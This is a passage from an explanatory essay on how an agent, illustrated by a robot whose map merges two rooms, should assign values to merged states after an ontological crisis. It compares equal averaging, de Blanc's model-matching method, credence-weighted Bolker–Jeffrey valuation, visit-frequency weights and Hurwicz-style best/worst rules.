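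The analogy with the robot is loose because an investor may not know which economic scenario will occur, while the robot has no such fact left to discover. The robot's value of 5 is therefore a compromise between two old values rather than a forecast.

Gravel, Marchant and Sen (2016), in *Conditional Expected Utility Criteria for Decision Making under Ignorance or Objective Ambiguity*, argue for averaging rather than using only the best and worst outcomes. They compare a decision that yields either $1 or $1,000,000 with one that could yield any whole number of dollars from $0 to $999,999. The first has the better best and worst cases, but they find the case for the second convincing because it does better on average. Whether it does depends on how utility relates to money. If every dollar adds the same utility, the equally weighted averages are 500,000.5 for the first and 499,999.5 for the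 second, so the first is slightly better. If utility is the square root of the money, the averages are 500.5 and about 667, so the second is much better. They treat equal weights as a restrictive special case, since an agent may find some members of a group more plausible than others.

People don't reliably value sets of outcomes by averaging. Vrijdags and Marchant (2015), in *From Uniform Expected Utility to Uniform Rank-Dependent Utility*, tested two conditions that, given some technical assumptions, amount to ranking sets by their equally weighted averages. One condition, Averaging, requires the union of two sets with no members in common to rank between them. The experimenters asked 193 people, mostly students, to choose between containers of 100 tickets, telling them which amounts of money were on the tickets but not how many tickets carried each amount. An estimated 73% preferred {30,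 27, 25, 23} to both {30, 23} and {27, 25}, although its average lies between theirs. In another test, 54% satisfied the condition. The choices were between gambles, so the results are only weak evidence about merges, but they count against defending the average as common sense.

The other condition, Restricted Independence, requires that adding the same new members to two sets of equal size not change which set ranks higher. The condition would fail without the restriction on size. Suppose AB and E each turn out to have one more door, which the old map listed as a separate place worth 0. E falls from 5.2 to 2.6, but AB falls only from 5 to 3.33, so AB overtakes E.

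### Counting the entries on the old map

The average depends on how many entries the old map has for each place, even if the building doesn't change. Suppose the map had listed B as two places, B1 and B2, each worth 0. AB would then get (10 + 0 + 0)/3 = 3.33. If the map had listed A twice instead, AB would get 6.67 and move from last to first in the ranking. With k entries for A and m for B, AB gets 10k/(k + m), so a mapmaker could bring its value as close to 0 or 10 as they liked by adding entries. Equal weighting therefore depends on an earlier decision about what counts as an entry. If the robot averages in stages, the result also depends on the order of the merges.

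In an example from Denœux, one investment pays 49, 70 or 2 in three economic scenarios, and another pays 22, 76 or 25. The averages are 40.3 and 41, so the second is preferred. If the first scenario is split in two according to whether there is life on Mars, the payoffs stay the same, but that scenario now counts twice. The averages become 42.5 and 36.25, so the first investment is preferred. An investor who then learned that Mars is lifeless would go back to three scenarios and switch to the second.

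Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, argues that this objection applies too broadly. He shows that no rule for decisions under ignorance can be unaffected by such splits and also meet four other plausible conditions. One of the four is that an option must rank above another if it is better in some state and worse in none.

A similar conflict arises for merges, and the proof is short. Take a rule that uses only the old values in a group, in no particular order, and suppose that

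- listing a place twice never changes the result, and
- raising one old value without lowering any other always raises the result.

Listing A twice turns {10, 0} into {10, 10, 0}, and listing B twice turns it into {10, 0, 0}. Both lists must get the same value as {10, 0} under the first requirement. But {10, 10, 0} must get a higher value than {10, 0, 0} under the second, because it raises one of the zeros to 10. So no rule can meet both requirements. The average meets only the second, while the maximum and the minimum meet only the first.

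Before averaging, the robot could delete B1 or B2 from its list if they were obviously two labels for one spot. A general method would need a principle for counting states. Gustafsson considers the principle that two states are different if and only if some possible option would have different outcomes in them, but he concedes that this would probably make the number of states grow enormously.

Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, objects that such a list can lead to terrible decisions. Someone who has seen 1,000 ravens, all black, can bet on the colour of the next one. There are more ways for a raven to be some other colour than to be black, so equal weights favour betting against black. Schwarz thinks a list might work if the evidence were neutral between its entries, but an agent using it would in effect be adopting credences.

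The robot also can average only over a list that it knows is wrong. It has discovered that A and B are one place, so a correct principle for counting places would give the room a single entry, and the robot has no value for that entry.

### Changing the scale

Averaging also requires cardinal utilities. Suppose the robot's numbers carry only the order of the places. It could then square them all without losing anything, because they are all at least 0 and squaring keeps their order. The averages come out very differently:

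| Numbers used | AB | CD | E | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 5.5 | 5.2 | CD, E, AB |
| Squared | 50 | 30.5 | 27.04 | AB, CD, E |

AB moves from last to first. Raising each value to the power 1.2, a much milder change, also puts AB first, with 7.92 against 7.74 for CD and 7.23 for E.

*Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) describes which calculations each kind of scale allows. Cardinal utilities form an *interval scale*, on which you can replace every value x by rx + s, with r positive. Averaging is allowed because the average of the new values is r times the old average plus s. On an ordinal scale, you can apply any strictly increasing function to the values, so you can't use the arithmetic mean, but you can use the median or any other value chosen by its position in the order.

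The median depends only on order when a group has an odd number of members. For the values 10, 9 and 2, it is 9. AB has only two members, so its median is usually taken to be their average, which ordinal values don't allow. This leaves only the best and the worst value to choose from.

If the robot's values came from choices between gambles, squaring them isn't allowed, because it would change which gambles are equally good. In the gamble between A and B that is exactly as good as E, the chance of A would fall from 0.52 to 0.27. This rules out the rescaling that would change the average, but it is an odd defense because the merge has made those gambles meaningless. The robot can keep the numbers as a record of what it used to want, though it can no longer check them by offering itself the same gambles.

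### Letting behaviour choose the weights

Researchers still use equal weights to shrink models that are too big. In *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026) apply them to transition probabilities. If an action leads to a third state with probability 0.1 from one of two old states and never from the other, the probability from the merged state is 0.05. They prove that the merged model can overstate or understate the agent's chance of reaching its target. They also study two alternatives that keep a range of possibilities, from worst to best, and the true chance always lies within that range.

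De Blanc's method, by contrast, uses the behaviour of the two models to pick the weights. It goes as follows:

1. Describe each model by its transition probabilities for every action, and by the probability of every sensor reading in each state.
2. Set up two *stochastic maps*, which send a state to a probability distribution over states. One, φ, goes from new states to old ones. The other, ψ, goes from old to new. (De Blanc calls it φ⁻¹, although it may not be a true inverse.)
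3. Use each model to simulate the other. Start in a new state, translate it with φ, take an action in the old model, translate the result back with ψ, and compare it with what the new model predicts directly. Do the same starting from old states, and compare the sensor readings too.
4. Add up the mismatches, and adjust φ and ψ to make the total as small as possible.
5. Give each new state the expected old utility under φ. If φ(s | t) is the weight that a new state t puts on an old state s, then U'(t) is the sum of φ(s | t) × U(s) over all the old states s.

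The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures the mismatch between a correct distribution P and an approximation Q. It is the sum of P(i) × ln(P(i)/Q(i)) over all outcomes i. It is 0 if P and Q are the same, and infinite if an outcome has zero probability under Q but not under P.

The last step is a weighted average, so the method needs cardinal utilities as much as equal averaging does.

### The corridor in reverse

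De Blanc's corridor grew from four squares to five. To see what the method does in a merge, reverse the story. An agent believes in a corridor of five squares, worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 from left to right, and learns that there are only four. The matching criterion treats the two models alike, so the same pair of maps works in this direction, with their roles exchanged. De Blanc's second matrix, which took four old squares to five new ones, now takes the four new squares to the five old ones. Its columns give the weights:

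| Old square | Old value | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **New value** | | **0** | **1.26** | **2.71** | **4** |

The second new square, for example, gets 0.014 × 0 + 0.715 × 1 + 0.270 × 2, or about 1.26. The result is sensible, since the ends keep their values, the squares keep their order, and the numbers are close to the 0, 1.33, 2.67 and 4 that even spacing would give. This merge is less drastic than the robot's, though, because the old middle square is shared between two new ones, and each new square draws almost entirely on neighbouring old squares whose values differ by 1.

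The weights measure similarity of behaviour. The 0.715 means that the new second square behaves mostly like the old second and partly like the old third, not that the agent is 71.5% confident of being in the old second square or that it spends 71.5% of its time there.

The small weights at the top of the table reveal a weakness. A corridor looks the same from either end, so the two middle values should be equally far from their nearest ends, but they are 1.26 and 1.29 away. Flipping the solution left to right would give a second solution, with middle values of 1.29 and 2.74, that matches the two models equally well. Since both solutions meet the criterion equally well, which one the agent ends up with depends on where its search started. De Blanc searched by *hill-climbing*, which makes small changes and keeps the improvements, and reports the best of 10 runs from random starting points.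 The program found several *local optima*, solutions that no small change improves.

### The robot's weights

Thomas Colthurst, commenting on the method, suggests treating the map between models as given, because evidence that overturns a model usually also shows how the old states relate to the new ones. The parcel test showed the robot this relation, so the robot can use its merge map f as ψ and only has to find φ. Let φ send AB to A with weight p and to B with weight 1 − p, and send CD to C with weight q and to D with weight 1 − q.

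Take the crossings described earlier, and suppose that a robot that tries to cross from E just stays there. Whatever p and q are, the old model simulates the new one perfectly. The mismatches all come from using the new model to simulate the old:

- From A, the old model gives C a probability of 0.9, and the translated prediction gives it 0.9q. The mismatch is 0.9 × ln(1/q).
- From B, which leads to D, it is 0.9 × ln(1/(1 − q)).
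- From C, which leads to A, it is ln(1/p).
- From D, which leads to B, it is ln(1/(1 − p)).

The total is smallest when p and q are both 0.5. So for this robot, de Blanc's criterion gives the same values as equal averaging, 5 for AB and 5.5 for CD.

The agreement is a coincidence in this building. In general, the best weight for each old place is proportional to the probability of arriving there, summed over every starting place and action. Suppose the old map lists B twice, both entries behave as B did, and a robot crossing from D is equally likely to arrive at either. The two entries split B's arrival probability, so A keeps half the weight and AB stays at 5. Equal averaging would lower AB to 3.33.

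But now two entries lead to D and only one leads to C, so D's weight rises to two thirds and CD drops from 5.5 to 5.33. With five entries for B, CD drops to 5.17 and E becomes the best room. The method is still sensitive to how many times a room is listed, but that room is now B, across the hall, instead of one of the merged rooms.

### Objections to the method

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and hopes that others will develop better ones. The method covers only models with finitely many states, and both models must have the same actions and sensor readings. For large models, finding the best maps is computationally intractable.

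In the forum discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter thinks that looking for specific algorithms is highly premature while so many philosophical problems remain. Another asks why de Blanc chose the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives a different answer if you swap the two distributions. For the robot, swapping them would leave the method unable to give any weights. The old model allows only A from C and only B from D, so the first mismatch would be infinite unless p = 1, the second would be infinite unless p = 0, and every choice of p would score equally badly.

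Colthurst objects mainly to the last step, combining φ with the old utilities. This produces a utility function on the new states, but perhaps not the one the agent wants. Suppose a robot wants to reach one end of a line with ten positions, worth 0 to 9, and learns that each is really ten smaller ones. If every small position inherits its old value, the values form a staircase. The robot gains nothing from nine steps out of ten, and then gains 1 all at once. It would presumably prefer every step to be worth 0.1. φ can spread its weights over several old positions, which would smooth the staircase, but only by luck, because the spread depends on how the positions behave and not on what the robot wants.

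Colthurst would instead have designers specify in advance that smooth, symmetrical and simple utility functions are more plausible. The robot would pick the most plausible function for which the new positions inside each old one average to the old value. This works for a split, but in a merge the same condition would require AB to be worth both 10 and 0. The robot could relax the condition and stay as close to the old values as possible. If it measured closeness by squared differences, it would get the equal average again. The designers' preferences for smoothness, symmetry and simplicity could then move AB away from 5, by an amount that depends on the strength of those preferences.

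## Weighting by prior credence

Equal averaging and de Blanc's method both ignore where the robot thought it was. If the robot had been nearly sure it was at A and not at B, it might want the 10 to count for more than the 0. Weighting by prior credence gives a new state t the expected old value of its merged group:

U'(t) = sum over s in the group of P(s | group) × U(s)

Here P(s | group) is the robot's credence, just before the update, that it was in old state s given that it was somewhere in the group. Suppose its owner had switched it on in an unfamiliar corner of the building, and its credences were 0.36 in A, 0.04 in B, and 0.2 in each of C, D and E. Its credence in A, given that it was at A or B, was 0.36 / 0.4 = 0.9. The value of AB is therefore 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

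### Jeffrey's formula

The rule comes from a version of decision theory that Richard Jeffrey developed in the 1960s and Ethan Bolker put on an axiomatic footing. In Bolker–Jeffrey theory, credences and utilities both belong to propositions, such as "it will rain tomorrow" or "the robot is at A". If X and Y can't both be true, and the agent gives "X or Y" some credence, its utility V is

V(X or Y) = [P(X) × V(X) + P(Y) × V(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

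If we substitute A for X and B for Y, this becomes the rule for room AB. We get the rule for larger groups by adding one old state at a time.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains the formula with a picnic. You most want it to be in Alder Park, then Buckeye Park, then Cedar Park, and you think Buckeye Park is very unlikely. Hearing that Cedar Park is ruled out should please you almost as much as hearing that the picnic is in Alder Park. The formula divides by P(X) + P(Y) because being unlikely doesn't make something undesirable. Without the division, "A or B" would be worth only 3.6 to the robot, just because the robot thought it was probably somewhere else.

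The central axiom behind the formula is *averaging*. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) states that if X and Y are incompatible and X is better than Y, then "X or Y" is worse than X and better than Y. If X and Y are equally good, "X or Y" is as good as either. *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (Bradley, 2006) gives the reason, which is that a prospect can be no better than the best way it could come true and no worse than the worst.

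The averaging axiom alone puts the value of AB somewhere between 0 and 10. A further axiom, *impartiality*, connects that value to the agent's credences. Suppose X and Y are equally good, and Z is better or worse than both. If "X or Z" is exactly as good as "Y or Z", then X and Y must be equally probable. Impartiality requires this test to give the same result for every such Z. Bolker proved that if preferences satisfy both axioms and some technical conditions, then some credences and utilities represent those preferences and obey the formula.

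Broome points out that the theory doesn't need gambles. A gamble ties an outcome to a chance event that may be unable to cause it, as when a coin toss is supposed to decide tomorrow's weather. "X or Y" keeps the probabilities that X and Y already have. This suits the robot because its lift rides no longer measure anything.

### Three credences, three rankings

Suppose the robot thought C and D equally likely, so that CD is worth 5.5. The rank of AB then depends on the robot's credence in A given "A or B":

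| Credence in A | AB | CD | E | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 5.5 | 5.2 | AB, CD, E |
| 0.53 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.2 | CD, AB, E |
| 0.3 | 3 | 5.5 | 5.2 | CD, E, AB |

AB overtakes E when the credence in A passes 0.52 and overtakes CD when it passes 0.55, so a small change in credence can move AB from last place to first. The rule in effect treats the merged room as a lift ride with some chance of A, and the robot valued the ride with a 0.52 chance of A exactly as much as E.

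A robot that has lost its credence can recover it from its preferences. If it would have valued learning "I am at A or B" as much as learning "I am at C", then "A or B" was worth 6 and its credence in A was 0.6.

### What the rule keeps

The best argument for the rule is that a Bolker–Jeffrey agent already had a value for "A or B" and can use it for AB. "A or B" still makes sense on the new map, where it is true whenever the robot is in room AB. "At A but not at B" is now impossible. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay defending Bolker–Jeffrey theory, holds that a model should include only events the agent thinks possible, so the robot should drop that proposition and keep "A or B". It can't use the value of "A and B" for AB, because "A and B" was a contradiction on the old map and the theory doesn't rank contradictions.

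The argument extends to more complicated propositions. Say that a proposition about the robot's location *survives* if it never separates two members of a merged group. "A or B or E" survives, for example, but "A or E" doesn't. The five old places give 31 propositions, counting every non-empty set of places, and 7 of them survive. The rule preserves the value of all 7, as long as each new room inherits the total credence of its old entries. To see why, take a surviving proposition S. Its old value was

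V(S) = [sum over s in S of P(s) × U(s)] / P(S).

We can add up the terms one merged group at a time. The rule defines U'(t) so that the terms for the group that became t add up to P(t) × U'(t). So V(S) equals the sum of P(t) × U'(t) over the new rooms in S, divided by P(S), which is the value of S in the new model. For "A or B or C or D", the old calculation is (3.6 + 0 + 1.2 + 1) / 0.8 = 7.25, and the new one is (0.4 × 9 + 0.4 × 5.5) / 0.8 = 7.25.

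All 21 comparisons between surviving propositions therefore keep their old direction. Equal averaging can't guarantee this, and here it ranks CD above AB, although the robot would have been much happier to learn "A or B" than "C or D". The robot still loses its preferences about A alone or B alone, as it must under any rule. For example, it used to prefer E to B, and now prefers AB to E.

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, a LessWrong post, gives a broader reason for starting from propositions. An agent that values events directly never needs a utility function over complete descriptions of the world, so it has less to rebuild when its theory of physics changes. A reviewer calls this at best a hint of a solution, because the framework doesn't specify what language the propositions are in or how their desirability changes with observations. In the robot's case, the merge map determines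 which old propositions about places match the new ones.

The rule also avoids the problem of counting entries. If the old map had listed B twice, the robot could have split its credence of 0.04 between the two entries, and AB would still be worth 9. The proof that no rule can both ignore duplicates and respond to every increase in value applied to rules that use only the old values, and this one also uses credences. But the rule avoids the problem only if the credences don't depend on the number of entries. A robot that spreads its credence evenly over its map's entries will get the same result as the equal average.

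A second argument is that the rule minimises *expected squared error*. If p is the credence in A and the room gets the value v, the expected squared distance from the old values is

p(10 − v)² + (1 − p)v² = 100p(1 − p) + (v − 10p)²,

which is smallest when v = 10p. With p = 0.9, it is 9 if AB gets 9, and 25 if AB gets 5. This argument is weaker than it looks, because it relies on squaring. If the robot minimised the expected absolute distance instead, AB would get 10 whenever p was above 0.5, and 0 whenever p was below it. And these are distances from the robot's old opinions, which may not be errors about the room.

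### A question that had no answer

The robot's credence of 0.9 was that it was at A, given that it was at one of these two places. It turns out that there was nothing to be right or wrong about. De Blanc distinguishes uncertainty about which model is correct from uncertainty about which state the world is in according to a model. The 0.9 expressed uncertainty about the state, within a model the robot has since rejected, so it's odd to use it to set the value of the room.

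The objection doesn't arise on a map that is merely too coarse, where the weighted average is an ordinary forecast.

The robot would have been glad to learn that it was at A or B, because it expected to be at A. A defender can reply that this attitude was real even though the question wasn't, and that the robot can stay glad. But the old "A or B" and the new AB differ under a test from Samet and Schmeidler (2019), *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*. They count an event as a *consequence* if adding detail makes it no better or worse. In their example, a researcher called Eve has submitted a paper to a journal. Having it accepted is exactly as good as having it accepted with Alice as the editor, because once the paper is in, Eve doesn't care who handled it. The old "A or B" failed this test, since adding "and it's A" raised its value to 10. The new AB passes, at least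 as far as A and B are concerned, because there is no such detail to add. The rule therefore gives a consequence the value of news that covered both a better and a worse possibility.

How much this matters depends on whether an agent has any basic values. In Bolker's version of the theory, every proposition divides into more specific ones, and its value is always an average over them. Broome's example is a refreshing swim with friends, which might include a cramp, which might lead to drowning. On this view the 10 for A was already an average over many ways of being at A, and the 9 for AB is another such average. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* instead separates basic desires from derived ones. An agent's *concerns* are propositions that settle everything it ultimately cares about, and their utilities don't depend on its beliefs. Jeffrey's formula derives the other utilities from these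 but doesn't constrain the utilities of the concerns. If A and B were concerns and AB is a new one, the robot can't use the formula to work out what AB is worth.

### Same values, different priors

Suppose two robots value the five places identically, but the first has a credence of 0.9 in A given "A or B", and the second has a credence of 0.3. Both then accept the new map. The first values AB at 9 and heads there, while the second values it at 3 and heads for CD. They now agree about everything in the building, and no further evidence could bring their values together, because the new map no longer distinguishes A from B.

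Weighting the merge by prior credence turns a difference in belief into a permanent difference in value. Other disagreements that come from belief usually end when the beliefs converge. For example, if two people agree that a picture should go up, but only one thinks that it takes a hammer, only that person will want one, and this disagreement will end once they agree about the wall.

A Bolker–Jeffrey theorist can say that the robots never had the same values, since they ranked "A or B" differently. Their whole rankings did differ, but *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* would say that their basic desires were the same, and that any set of basic desires is compatible with any set of credences.

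The value one agent gives the merged state can also depend on when she changes her mind. Suppose Ines valued waking up as herself at 10 and her copy's waking up at 0, and cared only about the soul, so she needs a rule for valuing the merged state W. If she stops believing in souls on an ordinary evening, with a credence of 0.999 that no machine will touch her, W gets 9.99. If she stops on a night when she is 99% sure the machine will copy her, W gets 0.1, even though her new view of persons is the same.

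The robot's parcel test has an even stranger result. Just before looking for the parcel it had left at A, the robot was certain of being at B, so AB gets 0. If it had left the parcel at B and looked for it at A, AB would get 10. To avoid this dependence on the direction of the test, the robot could use a standard credence, such as the one it had when its owner switched it on, or the one it would have at a random moment in a typical week. It would then need a reason to prefer one standard to another. An agent that foresaw the effect might also have a motive to time its discoveries.

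Bolker's axioms seem to make things worse, because they don't single out one pair of credences and utilities. Suppose we take the robot with a credence of 0.53 in A given "A or B", multiply its credence in each place with utility U by 1 + 0.1U, rescale the credences to add up to 1, and replace each U with 2U / (1 + 0.1U). A, C, E, D and B are then worth 10, 7.5, 6.84, 6.67 and 0, and the credence in A given "A or B" rises to 0.69. These numbers represent the same preferences between propositions as the old ones. Samet and Schmeidler describe this freedom as a trade-off, in which more optimistic credences go with less "content" utilities. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, count it against the theory, because it leaves no clear separation between an agent's beliefs and desires.

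It does little harm here. With the new numbers, CD gets 7.10, AB 6.93 and E 6.84, so the order is the same as before. But the robot has to take its credences and utilities from the same description. If it combined the credence of 0.69 with the original utilities, AB would get 6.93 and CD 5.5, so AB would wrongly come first.

### Places the robot had ruled out

If the robot was certain that it wasn't at A or B, perhaps because it believed that side of the building was sealed, then P(A) + P(B) = 0 and the formula divides zero by zero. Replacing the zeros with tiny credences doesn't solve the problem, because the value of AB depends on their ratio, and the robot's certainty gives it no basis for choosing one. If A and B get one in a billion each, AB is worth 5, but if B gets two in a billion, AB is worth 3.33. The robot could treat its credence in A given "A or B" as basic, instead of calculating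 it from the separate credences, but then it would need an opinion about where it would be if it were somewhere it thought impossible.

If only B had zero credence, B's value would have no influence and AB would be worth 10, the same as A. This would break the averaging axiom, which requires "A or B" to be strictly worse than A. Broome notes that the axiom therefore excludes every proposition with zero probability, and that Bolker was content to leave them out.

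*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* presents this as a virtue, since an agent shouldn't have to rank things it is sure can't happen. Mongin and Baccelli call it unpalatable, because events with zero probability matter when an agent learns and acts over time. An ontological crisis is an example, since the robot's old model assigned zero credence to A and B being the same place. One commenter on the essay adds that in infinite models an event with zero probability can still occur. If a physical constant could take any value in a continuous range, each exact value may have probability zero, even though one of them is correct.

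### When behaviour sets the weights

Work on state abstraction uses the same formula with more general weights, given by a *state-weighting function*. Abel and colleagues and *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) both allow any weighted average of the merged states' rewards. One grouping of states is therefore compatible with many merged models, as *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* points out.

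A common choice is to weight each old state by how often the agent visits it. Let d(s) be the share of time an agent spends in state s when it follows a given *policy*, or rule for choosing actions. Pavse and Hanna set the weight of s to d(s) divided by the total d for its merged group. They prove that, if merged states have equal rewards, the policy earns the same average reward in the merged model as in the original. When value depends only on place, these weights also preserve the average value, even if the merged states have different values. If the robot spends 36% of its time at A and 4% at B, they contribute 3.6 to its average value per step. The merged room, worth 9 and occupied 40% of the time, also contributes 3.6.

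The guarantee holds only for the policy that supplied the weights. Pavse and Hanna warn that data from one policy produces a merged model with the wrong transitions for evaluating another. In *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Mustakim and Lehnert (2026) weight a model's errors by visits, discounted in the same way as rewards. They can therefore tolerate large differences between states when the agent rarely visits some of them, but their bound depends on a policy and a starting point. For the robot in the hall, the starting point determines the value of AB. If the robot starts at A, it moves between A and C until a failed crossing strands it at E. It never visits B, so AB gets 10. If it starts at B, AB gets 0.

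Weights that follow behaviour can even make the worse of two actions look better. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* has a small example:

| Action | Reward in state 0 | Reward in state 1 | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1/6 | 1 | always state 0 |
| β | 0 | 1/2 | either state, with equal chances |

An agent that cares only about its next reward should choose α in both states. Suppose we merge the states and weight them by how often the agent would visit each if it always took the same action. With α it would always be in state 0, so α appears to give a reward of 1/6. With β it would spend half its time in each state, so β appears to give 1/4. The agent therefore picks β, which gives less reward than α in both states. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) notes that the reversal persists if the agent cares slightly about later rewards.

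Russo (2020), in *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States*, shows that the way an agent uses such weights matters. *Policy iteration* repeatedly estimates the value of the current policy and then switches to whatever looks best. Even if the agent weights the estimates by the current policy's visits, a large switch can take it to states that had little weight. Its average loss per step can then grow in proportion to ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest gap within any group between the values of the same action. If the agent uses these weights and also changes its policy only a little at a time, the loss stays below ε.

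These remedies are for an agent that can keep visiting the old states separately. Once the robot knows that A and B are one room, it has no more separate visits to count, and the old counts reflect its old preferences. A competent robot used to go to A whenever it could and avoid B. If 19 of every 20 of its visits were to A, it values AB at 9.5, while a clumsy robot with the same values that visited both equally often values AB at 5. The better the robot was at getting what it wanted, the closer the value of AB is to the higher of the two old values. E had only one entry on the old map, so its value gets no such boost.

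### Two routes to one room

Suppose the north corridor leads to A and the south corridor to B. On the old map, taking the north corridor was worth 10 and taking the south corridor was worth 0. On the new map, both lead to AB, so if AB is worth 9, taking either corridor is worth 9.

Oddly, the 9 doesn't match either choice. In Bolker–Jeffrey theory, the value of "A or B" measures how welcome it would be as news. A robot free to decide how to make "A or B" true would have taken the north corridor, so the option was worth 10 to it. Broome discusses the gap between news and choice using two twins who think alike. Each can be nice or nasty. They get 5 each if both are nice and 1 each if both are nasty. If only one is nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets 0. Learning that you will be nice is good news, because your twin probably will be too, but being nasty gets you more whatever your twin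 does. Broome concludes that Bolker–Jeffrey theory may fail as a theory of decision but works well as a theory of valuation. The robot needs to value the room, but it will use that value to decide where to go.

The rule was meant to keep the old ranking of everything that survives the change of map, but it does so only for propositions about places, not for propositions about how the robot gets there. The robot used to rank going to E above taking the south corridor, and now ranks it below. Yet "I take the south corridor" makes as much sense on the new map as on the old one, and *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* holds that a good model should include propositions about the agent's own acts.

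Adding the route to the new states would also keep those rankings, but it would bring back the pointless preference for one door over the other. A defender can instead say that the corridors' value was derived entirely from the places they led to, and that the robot should recalculate it. But the value of "A or B" was also derived, from the values of A and B and the robot's credences. The defender needs a reason to protect that derived value while letting the others change.

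## Taking the best or the worst old value

A robot that has only its old ranking can't use any of the averages, but it can take the maximum or the minimum. Let M again be the best old value in a merged group and m the worst.

In 1951 Leonid Hurwicz, a Polish-American economist who later shared a Nobel prize, proposed a fixed mixture of the two, for decisions where the evidence is too thin to support probabilities. The agent picks a number α between 0 and 1 and sets

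U'(t) = αM + (1 − α)m

for every group. An α of 1 gives the maximum and an α of 0 gives the minimum. An α of 0.5 gives the midpoint, which keeps the largest miss as small as possible.

For the robot, AB gets 10α, CD gets 5 + α, and E keeps its 5.2. The order depends on α:

| α | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | E, CD, AB |
| 0.2 to 0.52 | CD, E, AB |
| 0.52 to 0.56 | CD, AB, E |
| Above 0.56 | AB, CD, E |

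α looks like a credence, and AB overtakes E at 0.52, just as it did when the robot weighted A by its credence. But credences can differ from group to group, and they respond to evidence. The robot has to use one α for all its groups, and nothing it could find out about the building would help it choose a number.

### In favour of the extremes

The maximum and the minimum use only the old ranking, so the rooms keep their order under either rule if the robot squares its values. The mixture has this advantage only when α is 0 or 1. With α = 0.5, it agrees with the equal average on this map, and squaring changes the order of the rooms in the same way.

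All three rules ignore duplicates, since listing a place again changes neither M nor m.

The order in which the robot discovers the merges doesn't affect the maximum or the minimum either. Suppose three old states worth 10, 4 and 0 turn out to be one. The maximum is 10 whether the robot learns this all at once or in two steps. The mixture with α = 0.5 gives 5 if the robot merges all three at once. If it merges the 10 and the 0 first, it gets 5, and merging that with the 4 gives 4.5. If it merges the 10 and the 4 first, it gets 7 and then 3.5. A robot that uses the mixture therefore has to remember the maximum M and the minimum m for every group.

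Whether an extreme value makes sense depends on what the set of old values stands for. Geist and Endriss (2011), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, list three things that a set of objects can mean to an agent:

- Complete uncertainty: the agent will get one of the objects and has no control over which.
- An opportunity set: the agent will get one of the objects and can choose it.
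- A joint outcome: the agent will get all of them.

Taking the maximum suits an opportunity set, from which the agent chooses what it gets. *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), explains that an agent that cares only about what it ends up with is as happy to choose from two things as to be given the better one. Under complete uncertainty, taking the maximum is extremely optimistic and taking the minimum is extremely pessimistic.

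None of the three fits the merged room exactly, but a joint outcome comes closest, because whatever the robot liked about A and whatever it disliked about B are now in the same place. The robot can't choose A over B, or be unlucky and get B instead of A, because there is only one room. Suppose it valued A at 10 because of a charging point, and B at 0 only because it had never noticed anything useful there. The merged room has the charging point, so the maximum, 10, seems right. But if it valued B at 0 because of a leaking pipe that could ruin its electronics, the minimum would be safer. Either rule can be right, depending on why the robot held its old values, but both rules use only the values and ignore the reasons for them.

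The old ranking can't determine whether to take the best or the worst old value. In his lecture slides *Ranking Sets of Objects*, Endriss (2011) asks what an agent's ranking of objects implies about its ranking of sets of them, and answers "in general, nothing". *Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting* (Chang, 2026) makes a related point using a well-known experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. People tend to prefer the certain programme when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and the gamble when they are described as deaths.

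On Chang's reading, people rank the possible outcomes the same way under both descriptions. They compare the best outcomes when the description mentions deaths and the worst outcomes when it mentions survivors. Chang proves that a switch like this can't be reduced to a change in preferences between single outcomes. So the robot's choice between the maximum and the minimum is a further attitude that isn't contained in its values for the five places.

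### One member decides

These rules ignore credences, so a single extreme member can determine a room's value, however unlikely the robot thought that member was. The minimum gives AB a value of 0 even if the robot had a credence of 0.9 in A given "A or B", and it would still do so if the credence in B had been one in a billion.

Schwarz has an example of how badly comparing worst cases can go in ordinary decisions. Two people walking in a park find a discarded plastic bag. One offers the other a million pounds, unless the bag contains a red tetrahedron with certain letters on it in green ink, in which case the other owes a penny. The worst result of accepting is losing a penny, while declining loses nothing, so anyone who compares worst cases has to turn the offer down.

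The minimum creates a similar problem for Ines. It makes W, her merged state of waking up, worth 0, so she must value every ordinary morning no more than the outcome she used to dread, even if she put the chance of the machine at one in a thousand. The maximum makes W worth 10, so she has no reason left to mind the machine. That may be the right conclusion for someone who has stopped believing in souls, but it follows from the maximum only because 10 is more than 0.

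The rule also ignores every value between the best and the worst. A group with the values 10, 9, 9, 9 and 0 gets the same value as one with 10, 1, 1, 1 and 0, whatever α is.

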